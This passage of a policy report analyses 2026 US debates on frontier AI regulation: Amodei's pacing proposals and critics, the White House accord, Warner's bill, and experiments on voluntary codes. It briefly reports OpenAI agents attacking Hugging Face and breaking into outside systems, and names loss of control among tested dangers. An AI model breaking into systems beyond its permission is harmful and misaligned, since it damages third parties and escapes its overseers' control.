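| Pause | Rejected for AI development as a whole, though officials could stop particular models. |

A power to block is weaker than a licence if the company may go ahead until an official objects, and nearly as strong if the company must wait for the test results. Congress would have to choose between these versions, but either would go further than any of the six codes.

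Amodei wants companies to pay for harm when they "fail to exercise reasonable care", in a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He also wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed. This would rule out the immunity that Lummis proposed and preserve the lawsuits now under way, but it wouldn't make them easier to win. The patient who received the wrong dose would find her case just as hard to prove.

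Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, the world would lose great benefits, and he believes developers can build AI safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop building AI if it no longer believed this.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues for pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiating an international slowdown. If the talks failed because China was determined to race, American companies would resume, going as slowly as they could without losing. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects a reliable solution to alignment to take many years. America's lead over China is much shorter, so the group thinks a domestic slowdown can't make the risk very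 small.

Most of this disagreement is about how hard alignment is. Amodei's plan makes sense if alignment takes another year or two, since the American lead might last that long, but the plan would run out of time if alignment takes ten. His worry about authoritarian states is a stronger argument against an American pause than against a joint one, and the third step of his own September plan would need the same kind of cooperation with China as a joint pause.

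### Should a developer outline its own regulation?

Five days after the first essay appeared, Dave Karpf, a scholar of political communication, published a reply, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). Karpf thinks Amodei is sincere but objects to any industry outlining its own regulation, however good its leaders' intentions. He argues that every proposal benefits Anthropic, that the company could revise any that hindered it, and that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. Karpf points instead to powers the government already has, citing Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who argued that the commission could do much more to hold AI companies liable.

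Karpf is most persuasive on embedded evaluators. Amodei had cited the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. Karpf replies that banks admit these supervisors only because the government requires it and can impose huge fines. Without that threat, he expects a relationship like the one between Enron and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the company collapsed in 2001.

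He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earned a similar salary, the money would come from people deeply invested in Anthropic. If they earned a fifth as much as equally skilled Anthropic employees working beside them, they would eventually apply for jobs there, and an evaluator who hopes to be hired has a reason not to embarrass the company. Karpf quotes another critic, SE Gyges, who considers METR understaffed and not meaningfully independent, and thinks Anthropic could revoke any authority it has.

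Part 2 deals with some of these objections. Under the proposed law, Anthropic couldn't dismiss the evaluators when they became inconvenient. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Amodei also wrote that big tech should not be trusted to regulate itself. This wasn't simply a response to Karpf, because in June, before the Hugging Face disclosure, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had already said transparency was no longer sufficient and asked governments to play a larger role.

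However, a legal duty doesn't settle the question of pay, and the banking precedent is less reassuring than either man suggests. Bank examiners work for public agencies, and American law makes senior examiners wait a year before joining a bank they have supervised. Even so, a review commissioned by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York after the 2008 crisis found its supervisors too deferential to banks. Evaluators from a small non-profit would have less protection from the same pressure, unless the law gave them secure funding and limited their ability to take jobs in the industry.

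### What slowing down would cost Anthropic

Anthropic's defenders can also point out that the company has started to slow down without a law. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that it postponed pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. It paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security. When a model advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on improving future models, though safety researchers can use it during the wait.

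The AI Futures Project has estimated how much time some of these measures would gain, assuming that companies apply each waiting period to every improvement. Its figures are medians from models with wide uncertainty.

| Measure | Status | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Anthropic is doing it | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait | Anthropic is trying it | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research |
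| 60- to 90-day wait | Amodei wants it in law | About 2 months until AI fully automates AI research |
| 15% cap on the share of computing power spent on improving capabilities | Proposed by Larsen and Dean | About a year until an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself ever faster |

The six-week postponement gains little time because research continues during it. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect, but even if it were several times larger than estimated, the postponement would gain only a couple of weeks. By the group's figures, the cap on computing power would gain far more time than anything Anthropic has adopted. Lifland reports disagreeing with Amodei about how promising the cap is compared with blocking models at capability thresholds.

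A delay that is small for the whole field can still hurt one company. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A paused release also means lost sales. A Reuters report in the Straits Times noted that Anthropic's 14 days fell well short of the 60 to 90 that Amodei recommended, and described this as a sign of investor pressure on AI companies. Anthropic had gone public earlier in November, and its shares were up about 8% on the morning of the announcement. That proves little by itself, but it doesn't suggest that investors expected the slowdown to hurt.

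Anthropic would give up less under a binding law than by acting alone. Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A leading developer keeps its lead if its competitors slow down by the same amount. The steps Anthropic has taken alone are therefore better evidence of its sincerity than its request for a law.

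In October Politico obtained a confidential draft of that request, which Anthropic had prepared for Congress. The draft would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion of damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*. The damage threshold in California's vetoed SB 1047 was $500 million. The Hugging Face attack did far less damage than either figure, so to block the model, officials would have needed to show what it might do next. A company spokesperson defended the proposals as sensible. A high threshold can keep officials from blocking harmless products, or it can make a strong power almost unusable, and it is unclear from the number alone which Anthropic intended.

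Amodei later said that congressional offices had asked Anthropic for its ideas as legislative text, that his team had gone beyond the intended scope, and that he hadn't read the result, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). If that account is right, some of Anthropic's influence over the agenda came from Congress asking for its help.

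### Who enlarged the menu?

People were already publicly discussing a slowdown when Amodei wrote his first essay. His main opponents were outside the AI companies. Trump had dismissed calls for regulation, and *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic. Critics such as Lifland wanted something stronger. The White House accord, signed 17 days after the September essay, included outside evaluation but no limit on the speed of development. The slowdown proposal remains unresolved, and its prospects may improve when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January.

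This history is hard to reconcile with a simple account of agenda-setting power, in which developers control what the government considers and keep strict options off the agenda. One developer asked for compulsory testing, a government veto and a waiting period. Four leading companies endorsed a slowdown, and the White House still wouldn't adopt it.

The case that developers set the agenda rests on which form of slowdown got attention. Campaigners had spent three years asking for a pause. When Amodei proposed a milder version, it became world news within a day, and he then told Congress that a pause was infeasible. A legislator who takes the five principles as the full range of serious options may never consider a compute limit. That would be capture through framing even if Amodei is sincere and the principles are good.

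Developers had less control over the timing. OpenAI didn't choose to have its agents attack Hugging Face, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, endorsed a slowdown only after more than 1,000 people from the industry had signed a letter. Faster progress and a serious accident could have put a slowdown on the agenda without his endorsement. Records of what congressional staff were discussing in July and August would help show whether he joined an existing debate. If their interest began in mid-September, his endorsement probably mattered more than the accident.

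The next Congress will provide better evidence. If committees hold hearings on compute limits and a pause as well as on the five principles, that would suggest developers don't control which options Congress considers. If those options have willing sponsors and still get no hearing, it will be important to find out who objected. Lobbying against a stricter bill, the kind of open defence that Bachrach and Baratz predicted, would be especially informative. For example, Anthropic's lobbyists might accept a threshold well below $1 billion, or they might fight it while Amodei continues to call for a government veto.

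Amodei has said that Anthropic may lengthen the 14-day wait, and that it will continue the training delay past January if it isn't satisfied with its safety work. If Anthropic extends both while its rivals continue at full speed, it will be hard to argue that the company wanted a slowdown only on terms that suited it.

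## Independent approval: the White House accord of September 2026 and the bills beside it

Amodei first asked for a government veto in June 2026, three months before his essay on pacing. He wanted rules like those for aircraft, under which a model that failed a safety test could not be released to the public. On 29 September he signed a White House accord that provides for auditors but gives nobody a veto. The same day, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a bill that would make developers show new models to a government board before release, but one Republican stopped the bill.

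### Amodei's request in June

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which Anthropic released with proposed legislation, Amodei explained why he had waited. In 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly which dangers would appear or how to test for them, so early rules might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. Anthropic therefore supported disclosure laws such as California's SB 53, and hoped the disclosures would help legislators write precise rules later. Amodei thought the time for such rules had come after Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model good enough at hacking to threaten banks and essential infrastructure.

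His plan works like this:

1. Developers submit models above a compute threshold to a qualified outside tester.
2. The tester looks for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could speed up the other three.
3. If the tests show an unacceptable risk, the government can block the release or reverse it.
4. Officials can use this power only against those four dangers, and the law protects companies from political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

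The tester could be a government agency or a private body that the government authorises and inspects. Amodei added that future systems might resemble nuclear material more than aircraft and need rules stricter than a veto, but he didn't want to go beyond the current evidence.

Aviation is an imperfect model of independent approval for AI, because its regulator delegates some of the work to manufacturers. When the Federal Aviation Administration certified Boeing's 737 Max, Boeing's own employees did much of the certification work on the agency's behalf. The agency later showed that it had a real power to refuse by grounding the aircraft for 20 months, but only after two crashes had killed 346 people. An AI agency would also be tempted to delegate, because many of the people who know how to test frontier models work for the developers.

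### Evaluators, auditors and authorities

OpenAI had published a rival plan eight days before Anthropic's. Khan (2026) annotated it provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. The plan includes two kinds of outside check, neither of which can stop a release.

OpenAI proposed that the most capable models should have to be evaluated by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the US Commerce Department, before release. CAISI's job would be to recommend safeguards, "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would publish the findings and its response, then decide for itself whether to release the model.

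Under OpenAI's plan, each large developer would hire an auditor every year to check whether it follows the rules, including its own. Khan points out that the auditor would depend on the developer for its fee and would judge it against a framework the developer had written.

An authority can say no, and Amodei's plan has one.

Suppose a company plans to launch a model on 1 June, and tests in May show that it can guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Under OpenAI's plan, the company may launch anyway, as long as it publishes the findings and accepts the damage to its reputation. If the company's framework allowed the launch, an auditor who arrives in November may conclude that the company followed it. Under Anthropic's plan, the government can hold the model back until the safeguards work. But if the May tests were wrong, the government will have kept a harmless product from the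 public.

OpenAI's plan also leaves developers liable for severe harm, without blanket immunity. Khan thinks publicity before release and liability afterwards would be enough for most harms. Those measures are too weak for the worst harms, because a lawsuit can't undo a catastrophe. Khan also accepts that OpenAI had a legitimate reason to avoid putting a single government censor between a company and its customers.

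The rule for missed deadlines may matter as much as the missing veto. Under OpenAI's proposal, a developer could release its model without penalty if CAISI missed the deadline because it lacked staff or equipment. If CAISI could complete only two evaluations in time and companies submitted five models, they could release three without a finished evaluation. The agency would then have the least influence when it was busiest. Khan would match the agency's funding to its workload or replace the automatic permission with a short extension.

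American drug law once had a similar default. From 1938 a new drug could go on sale 60 days after the maker applied, unless the Food and Drug Administration objected. Frances Kelsey, the official who reviewed thalidomide, kept it off the market by repeatedly asking for more data, which restarted the 60-day period. In 1962, after the drug had caused thousands of birth defects abroad, Congress required the agency's explicit approval. This rule has a drawback too, because the agency has less reason to hurry when a drug stays off the market until it acts.

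Khan's deepest worry also applies to Anthropic's plan. There is no agreed way to measure loss of control or self-improving AI, and OpenAI wanted CAISI to develop the methods with developers. Whoever designs the tests largely decides what counts as dangerous, so Congress could pass a strict law with a veto and still end up with industry's standards unless the agency had the expertise to write its own.

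OpenAI's plan was its third position in about three years. In 2023 Altman asked for an agency that could revoke licences, and in 2025 he called prior approval "disastrous". By June 2026 the company wanted compulsory government testing, with no requirement that developers pass.

### The signing

Trump hosted the executives for lunch on 29 September. According to Mascellino, the signatories were Sundar Pichai for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Altman was speaking at OpenAI's developer conference that day. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the *New York Times* reported during his speech that OpenAI executives had brushed aside safety warnings months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems.

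It is unclear who drafted the accord. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, described it outside the White House as a statement of principles "on behalf of the industry". This is the best clue, though Johnson may have been speaking loosely. The accord's text also offers some evidence, because its layers of control and review cover something close to the outside audits of a developer's "internal controls, and governance structures" in OpenAI's June plan. But corporate lawyers have used this design for decades, so the similarity doesn't prove that OpenAI supplied it.

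The participants disagreed about what the accord meant. Duball reports that Zuckerberg told reporters "this is a start", and Basu reports that Amodei also called it "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated the matter as settled and wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. When a reporter asked why anyone should trust the companies to regulate themselves, Trump answered, "Because they're outstanding people."

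Trump said that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with people who misused AI. Duball notes that he left out the Federal Trade Commission. It can sue companies that deceive their customers, so it would be an obvious choice to enforce a public promise. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. If their auditors adopt those standards, the companies will have written the standards they are audited against as well as hired the auditors.

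### Bills that one senator could stop

Warner's bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. Roll Call gives the main terms:

- The board sets technical standards and security controls that it can enforce.
- Frontier developers write safety plans and give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release. For a launch on 1 March 2027, that means by 15 January.
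- They report safety and security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there is an imminent threat to national security.

Warner told the Senate that the bill was "as pared down as possible", and its reporting deadlines fit that description, since they are longer than California's. The bill's early access provision would have been the larger change.

| | OpenAI's plan, June | Anthropic's plan, June | White House accord, September | Warner's bill, September |
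|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding if enacted | Binding if enacted | None | Binding if enacted |
| Outside check | CAISI tests the model, and a hired auditor checks the company | An agency or an authorised private body tests the model | An outside auditor or evaluator checks the company's controls | The board gets early access to the model |
| Who can stop a release | The developer | The government | The developer | The developer, and perhaps the board through its standards |

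Warner asked for unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill at once if nobody objects. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, objected. He said the bill would give the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal law to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws, and he warned against legislating "hastily or in a closed manner".

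The complaint about haste was reasonable, since the bill didn't yet have a number. But Cruz chairs a committee that could have examined it. He told the Senate that he was working with John Thune, the Republican leader, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on his own bill about catastrophic risks. Everett and Gold had reported that morning, in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026), that the talks were at a standstill and that no committee would act before the election. Cruz told them he was frustrated by the delay.

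Those talks had apparently included a federal power to block unsafe models, which the accord lacks. On 14 September, two weeks before the accord, Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that the Senate negotiators' draft contained this power, along with a duty of care for AI companies and a provision overriding state AI laws. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, reported that the negotiators already disagreed about how far to go, but still considered the bill the most likely route to a law that year. Cruz, who had invited Altman to condemn prior approval in 2025, was himself negotiating over AI safety legislation by September 2026.

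Earlier in the month, a Republican bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, had failed on the Senate floor. Most headlines called it a "kill switch" bill. Its sponsor, John Kennedy of Louisiana, had pressed Altman for specific rules in 2023. Kennedy asked for unanimous consent on grounds of safety (The Express Tribune, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026), but his fellow Republican Rand Paul blocked the bill on 16 September (Touchberry, *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*, 2026). Bolt, who agreed with Paul, reports in *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI ‘Kill Switch’ Bill* (2026) that Paul cited the bill's risks and the need to understand AI regulation better first.

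A day before Kennedy's attempt, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) listed three proposals: Kennedy's, a ban on superintelligence that Bernie Sanders wanted, and a safety bill from Josh Hawley. Senators expected none of them to advance. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were also pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026).

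Under unanimous consent, the senator who wants the least regulation replaces the median legislator in Romer and Rosenthal's model. If he wants a strictness of 1 on the scale from 0 to 10 and the fallback is 0, he accepts nothing above 2. If he wants 0, no bill passes, even if the other 99 senators want one. The two objections are therefore poor evidence of what the Senate as a whole thought about AI safety. They show that the leadership hadn't scheduled an ordinary vote, in which blocking a bill would have taken more senators.

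Warner promised to keep pushing the bill and did not expect Congress to return until after the 3 November elections (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Brian Schatz, a Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, wanted the Senate to take up AI in the weeks between the election and the new Congress. At the end of November, Amodei was still asking for a federal law. When Democrats take control of both houses in January, Cruz will lose his chairmanship, but most bills will still need 60 votes in the Senate. They will also need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto.

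### Did the government keep approval off the menu?

On this evidence the government looks more responsible than the companies. Two of the six signatories had published plans for binding federal rules in June, and one of those plans included a veto. Two weeks before the signing, ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that the industry was urgently warning about its own products while Washington was in no rush to act. Trump opposed legislation, and Johnson promised "steady hands at the wheel" but no bill. The White House's AI policy framework, published earlier in the year, called for no new regulatory bodies and for federal law to override state AI rules, according to a machine-generated summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026).

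But the companies didn't share one position. Anthropic asked for a government power to block models, OpenAI's plan expressly excluded it, and Huang had opposed even a slowdown. A president who wanted to avoid a veto could therefore find support among the people at his lunch. The opposition to approval came from industry as well as government, though OpenAI stated its preference publicly and gave reasons, so it isn't evidence of anything underhand.

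Companies may also have shaped what the president believed. Trump told reporters that it was hard for outsiders to get into the models because "they're very complex". The former congressional staffer whom Wei and colleagues interviewed in 2024 had described companies keeping policy discussions technical to encourage that belief. Trump could equally have reached that view on his own, since he has opposed regulation of many industries. His argument also fits poorly with the accord, whose third layer depends on outsiders being able to get into the models, or at least into the company's controls.

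The administration may not have objected to approval itself. In early August it reportedly finished a framework for reviewing new frontier models, based on Trump's executive order of 2 June, and declined to publish it. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues the framework is voluntary "in name only". The Center is a left-leaning think tank that often criticizes Trump, but a wider group was uneasy about the secrecy. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated 9 September, AI policy advocates praised the administration's efforts and asked Trump to release the text.

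If the Center is right, the White House kept approval out of public law but exercised something like it in private. Amodei's plan would have limited officials to four dangers and protected companies against favouritism. Because the arrangement is unpublished, the public can't check whether it includes either safeguard. A developer that depends on the government's goodwill may treat a request as an order. That would reverse the usual picture of capture, because officials would hold the power and companies would want rules to restrain it. Without the text, outsiders can't tell how much a company risks by refusing.

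### Arguments for signing anyway

Writing for the Cato Institute, Londono presents self-regulation as an innovative solution but adds that it leaves other questions about frontier AI unanswered. Companies can change their own procedures in weeks, while Congress takes years, and their staff know where the weak points are. A voluntary standard also lets people try out auditing before a law fixes the details. Thom Tillis, a Republican senator, suggested something similar, with the industry working out which rules it could operate under, perhaps with a certificate like the international ones for quality management.

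Schatz responded by asking whether companies "rolling toward the biggest IPOs in human history" would put safety ahead of their share price. Anthropic went public in November, and its voluntary delays that month are evidence that a company can do so to some extent. But his question covers all six signatories, including those that have delayed nothing. Duball quotes Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who told NPR that only "robust legal liability", regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the danger.

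Khan's objection to auditors who depend on the companies they check also applies to the accord, unless somebody other than the company chooses and pays the auditors. Known remedies include having a public body assign the auditors and requiring companies to change them every few years. Because the United States has only about five frontier developers, Khan thinks the government could do the assessments itself, which might be quicker than building a private auditing industry. None of these remedies would require a veto, so the companies could accept them and keep control over releases.

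Another argument for the accord is that it is better than waiting for an international agreement. A treaty on frontier AI would need China's participation, inspectors and probably years of negotiation, while American companies can hire auditors now. That is a good reason to sign the accord, but it does little to justify stopping there, because Warner's bill didn't depend on China either and was available the same afternoon. The accord also omits a promise companies made in Seoul in 2024 to halt a model whose risks stayed too high.

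### Why the accord has an auditor and no veto

Everyone at the signing must have known about independent approval. It was under discussion, more clearly than any other option left out of a code had been when that code appeared. Anthropic had published a detailed plan for it, and Senate negotiators had included it in a draft. On the day of the signing, Hawley argued in the *Washington Post*, on national security grounds, for mandatory testing before deployment.

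The documented opponents of independent approval include OpenAI, which wanted developers to keep the final decision, and President Trump, who opposed new AI legislation generally. Cruz objected to Warner's particular board and to the lack of a plan for state laws. He and Trump also cited competition with China. None of them is on record as threatening to move a company abroad. Amodei shared the worry about arbitrary officials.

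The signatories agreed to an outside check on their own controls instead of independent approval. That changes the question from whether a model is safe enough to release to whether a company does what it planned to do. This resembles capture through framing, and OpenAI's plan had separated checking from deciding three months earlier. A simpler explanation also fits. An accord needs the agreement of everyone who signs it, just as unanimous consent needs the agreement of every senator, so the least willing party sets the limit. Anthropic would have accepted a veto, but that made no difference if OpenAI, Nvidia or the president wouldn't.

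Amodei brought approval back almost immediately, in the principles he published on 30 November. Three days after the lunch, *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026) reported that industry leaders were preparing for a Congress under Democratic control. That gave them a reason to want their own system working first, so that legislators would start from it. Under the administration's timetable, the companies must have their outside evaluators by 31 December 2026, three days before the new Congress begins.

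## Whether voluntary rules weaken demand for law: experiments and polls

Having auditors in place before a new Congress meets helps the companies only if it changes what legislators or voters want. Researchers have tested whether voluntary rules have this effect, but for tuna, plastic and insecticides rather than AI, and their results conflict.

### Activists, voters and officials

The strongest evidence that voluntary rules reduce demand for law comes from *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018), which reports survey experiments on five samples drawn from three groups of Americans.

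| Group | Who answered | When |
|---|---|---|
| Activists | 2,374 supporters of the Audubon Society, a bird conservation charity | October to December 2013 |
| Activists | 1,722 people who had signed an online petition on climate change | From February 2014 |
| Voters | 1,708 adults, weighted to match the US population | April 2014 |
| Officials | 923 politicians, administrators and staff | August to October 2015 |
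| Officials | 608 more from a new list | October 2016 |

Fewer than one in ten of the officials invited took part, and at least three quarters of those who did worked in local government.

The questions about bluefin tuna show how the experiments worked:

1. People read that tuna numbers were very low, but that a ban on sales would cost jobs. They said whether the government should ban sales.
2. They then imagined that all tuna companies had voluntarily agreed not to fish in 40% of the waters where the tuna live, and answered again. Others read 20% instead of 40%, or read that only half the companies had agreed.
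3. They answered a third time, with "all" changed to "half" or the reverse.

The other issues were fuel efficiency, genetically modified food, plastic packaging, wind turbines that kill birds, and neonics, a type of insecticide that can harm bees. The voluntary step always fell short of the law. For example, the law would ban plastic food containers, while the companies would make theirs from 30% or 70% recycled material.

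The table shows how much support for the law changed, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each range covers the first, second and third issues people considered.

| Sample | All companies, large step | All companies, modest step | Half of companies, large step | Half of companies, modest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audubon supporters | −20 to −21 | −13 to −16 | −2 to −3 | −1 to −3 |
| Petition signers | −17 to −19 | −10 to −13 | −1 | 0 to +1 |
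| Officials, 2015 | −11 to −12 | −7 to −10 | −2 to +1 | −2 to +1 |

A modest step by the whole industry reduced demand for law far more than a large step by half of it. Voters reacted in the same direction but didn't distinguish between large and modest steps, so an industry that cared only about voters could have promised only a modest step.

In 2016 the researchers varied the share of companies taking part more finely, and asked the new officials about four of the issues.

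| Share of companies taking part | Tuna | Fuel efficiency | Neonics | Plastic packaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −4 | −3 | −1 | −4 |
| 55% | 0 | −2 | −2 | −1 |
| 75% | −6 | −2 | −7 | −4 |
| 95% | −10 | −6 | −6 | −10 |
| 100% | −15 | −15 | −12 | −11 |

On three of the four issues, raising participation from 95% to 100% of companies made a difference of five points or more. In a working version of the paper, Malhotra and colleagues (2017) wrote that demand fell "only when nearly all companies" joined. In the published version, they wrote that it fell "most strongly" when all companies joined, which fits the numbers better because partial schemes also had some effect.

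Malhotra (2019), summarising the work for Stanford's business school, also reported simulations of the resulting political contest. Supporters of regulation won in 68% of cases without any voluntary action, in 16% after a modest industry-wide step, and in 4% after a large one. These figures depend on how the researchers modelled the contest, so they are weaker evidence than the survey answers.

Asking the same people several times may have exaggerated the importance of full membership, because someone who has just read about all companies acting will notice when the next question mentions only half. If we count only the first scenario each official read in 2015, support fell by 9 points when all companies acted and by 4 when half did, a much smaller gap. But in the 2016 sample, the same check left a gap of 10 points. Malhotra and colleagues ran two further experiments in March 2018, with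 about 2,000 people each, and found that asking for an opinion beforehand made little difference.

### One refusal among six companies

Full membership is easier to arrange in frontier AI than in food packaging because only a handful of companies have to agree, but a single refusal also lowers the membership rate more. If one of six companies refuses, membership drops to 83%. In the 2016 experiment, the officials' support for law fell by only about 5 to 8 points at that level, compared with about 13 when every company joined. Meta's refusal to sign the EU code may therefore have protected demand for law in Europe, while its signature on the White House accord removed an obvious gap in that accord's membership.

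It is less clear what "all" means for AI, however. The accord covers the best-known American developers but none of their Chinese competitors, and nobody can sign on behalf of everyone who modifies an open model. People who think of the industry as American may consider the membership complete, while others see major omissions.

The comparison with AI is weak for other reasons too. Participants in the experiments had to assume that the companies had kept their promises, whereas public evidence that AI developers have kept theirs is patchy. The stricter law was usually a ban, and people may think differently about a duty to pay damages. Participants also answered within minutes, with no campaigner pointing out gaps in the voluntary rules and no accident in the news. For AI, the attack on Hugging Face may have shaped opinion more than any code has.

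Even a large fall in support for a law wouldn't prove capture. If wind companies cut bird deaths by 60%, a ban on turbines would save fewer birds, so it is reasonable to want it less. It is more worrying that the voters gave companies as much credit for a 25% cut as for a 60% one.

### Evidence that promises leave demand alone or raise it

Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, ran two studies of how people react when companies adopt practices such as sustainable forestry or cage-free eggs. News of such a change might persuade people that the problem is being handled, or it might alert them to a problem that needs a law. Dana and Nadler found that it can increase support for legislation, though the effect depends on a person's politics. *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* (Kim, Macey and Underhill, 2023), which appears to refer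 to their work, describes the increase as moderate and strongest among conservatives. One possible reason is that conservatives take a company's endorsement as a sign that a rule won't ruin business.

Kim and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own, with over 2,800 people in total. They used real companies and asked about laws that governments had passed or were considering. In one, some people read about Coca-Cola's pledges on plastic waste before giving their opinion of a deposit scheme for bottles. The pledges made no significant difference to opinions of the scheme. They improved Coca-Cola's reputation but didn't make the company more persuasive when it took a side on the scheme.

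In the other experiment, the researchers tried to maximize the chance of shifting opinion. They chose neonics, the issue where earlier work had found the largest fall in support, and added praise for Walmart's efforts from the environmental group Friends of the Earth. Support for regulation rose by about 3 points out of 100. Reading about Walmart had two effects that largely cancelled out. People were more likely to think the problem was already being solved, which went with less support for a law, but they also thought Walmart was less likely to oppose a law, which went with more support.

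They also repeated the original test, in which a whole industry acts, and found no effect in the full sample. Among people who passed a check that they had taken in the information, support fell by less than two points. This is the most serious challenge to the earlier results because it tests the same situation. But Malhotra and colleagues had found a substantial fall among 2,016 Americans on the same issue in 2018. Because careful experiments disagree this much, a fall of 10 or 20 points is a poor guide to how an AI code would affect public opinion.

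*Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation* (Kolcava, 2022) tested whether criticising companies' voluntary promises restores any demand for law that the promises had reduced. The experiment involved 2,112 Swiss adults and used packaging and imported cars, two industries with a few large companies. Some people read about the companies' voluntary measures, some read the same text followed by an accusation of greenwashing (exaggerating what a company does for the environment), and others read a neutral text. The accusation made people think the measures were less effective, but barely increased their demand for law. People on the political right, whose views the accusation contradicted most, were the most likely to change their minds. Showing that AI developers have missed their commitments may therefore damage their reputations without much increasing public support for licensing.

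### How both findings could be true

Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would require what the companies had already announced. In the experiments that found a large fall in support, the law went much further than the promise, so both findings could be correct. For example, a pledge to sell only cage-free eggs shows that the practice is affordable and makes it seem fair to require it of every shop, but it may also weaken support for banning egg farming.

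California followed a similar pattern when it made developers' voluntary safety frameworks compulsory but dropped damages and audits. If AI codes increase support for putting the codes into law but reduce support for anything stricter, campaigners could win new laws and still lose every option the codes leave out. This would be capture through framing, but so far the effect on support is only a guess.

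Nobody seems to have published an experiment that tests the guess with AI commitments. A suitable one could work as follows:

1. Some people read that one developer has hired outside auditors, others that all the leading developers have, and a control group reads nothing about auditors.
2. Each person gives an opinion on one proposal, chosen at random: a law that requires the auditors, or one that lets the government block a release.
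3. Half of them also read about a real failure, such as the attack on Hugging Face.
4. The researchers ask again a month later.

If the guess is right, support for compulsory auditors should rise, especially when only one company has them, while support for the veto should fall when all the companies have auditors. The experiment would ideally include congressional staff, since a change in their views could matter even if the public's views stayed the same. Kim and colleagues warn that their results are little evidence of whether voluntary efforts make companies more credible to regulators or divert campaigners.

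### Promising just enough

Companies may also forestall a law by reducing the harm left for it to prevent, even if nobody's policy goals change. In a hypothetical example, an industry causes $20 million of harm a year, and a law would prevent all of it but cost the government $4 million a year to run. If the companies voluntarily prevent $17 million of the harm, the law would prevent only $3 million more, so it would no longer be worth its cost.

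*Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) models this contest over time between a regulator, companies and activists who can organise boycotts. Who benefits from boycotts and voluntary rules depends on whether the regulator is active. If it is, companies regulate themselves to forestall a law, which helps them and hurts the activists. If it is not, they do so to prevent or end a boycott, which helps the activists at the companies' expense. In the model, the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delay.

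In the United States, the 2023 commitments and the 2026 accord both followed proposals for stricter rules, which is consistent with companies using voluntary codes to forestall a law. But the same fears about AI could have produced both the proposals and the codes, and Anthropic has repeatedly asked for a binding law, which fits that explanation poorly.

In the model, a weak threat of legislation can be useful even if no law passes, because companies have less reason to adopt voluntary rules when a law is unlikely. The model also suggests that campaigners could lose by accepting a voluntary scheme too early, if a little more pressure would have produced a law.

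### What people say about regulating AI

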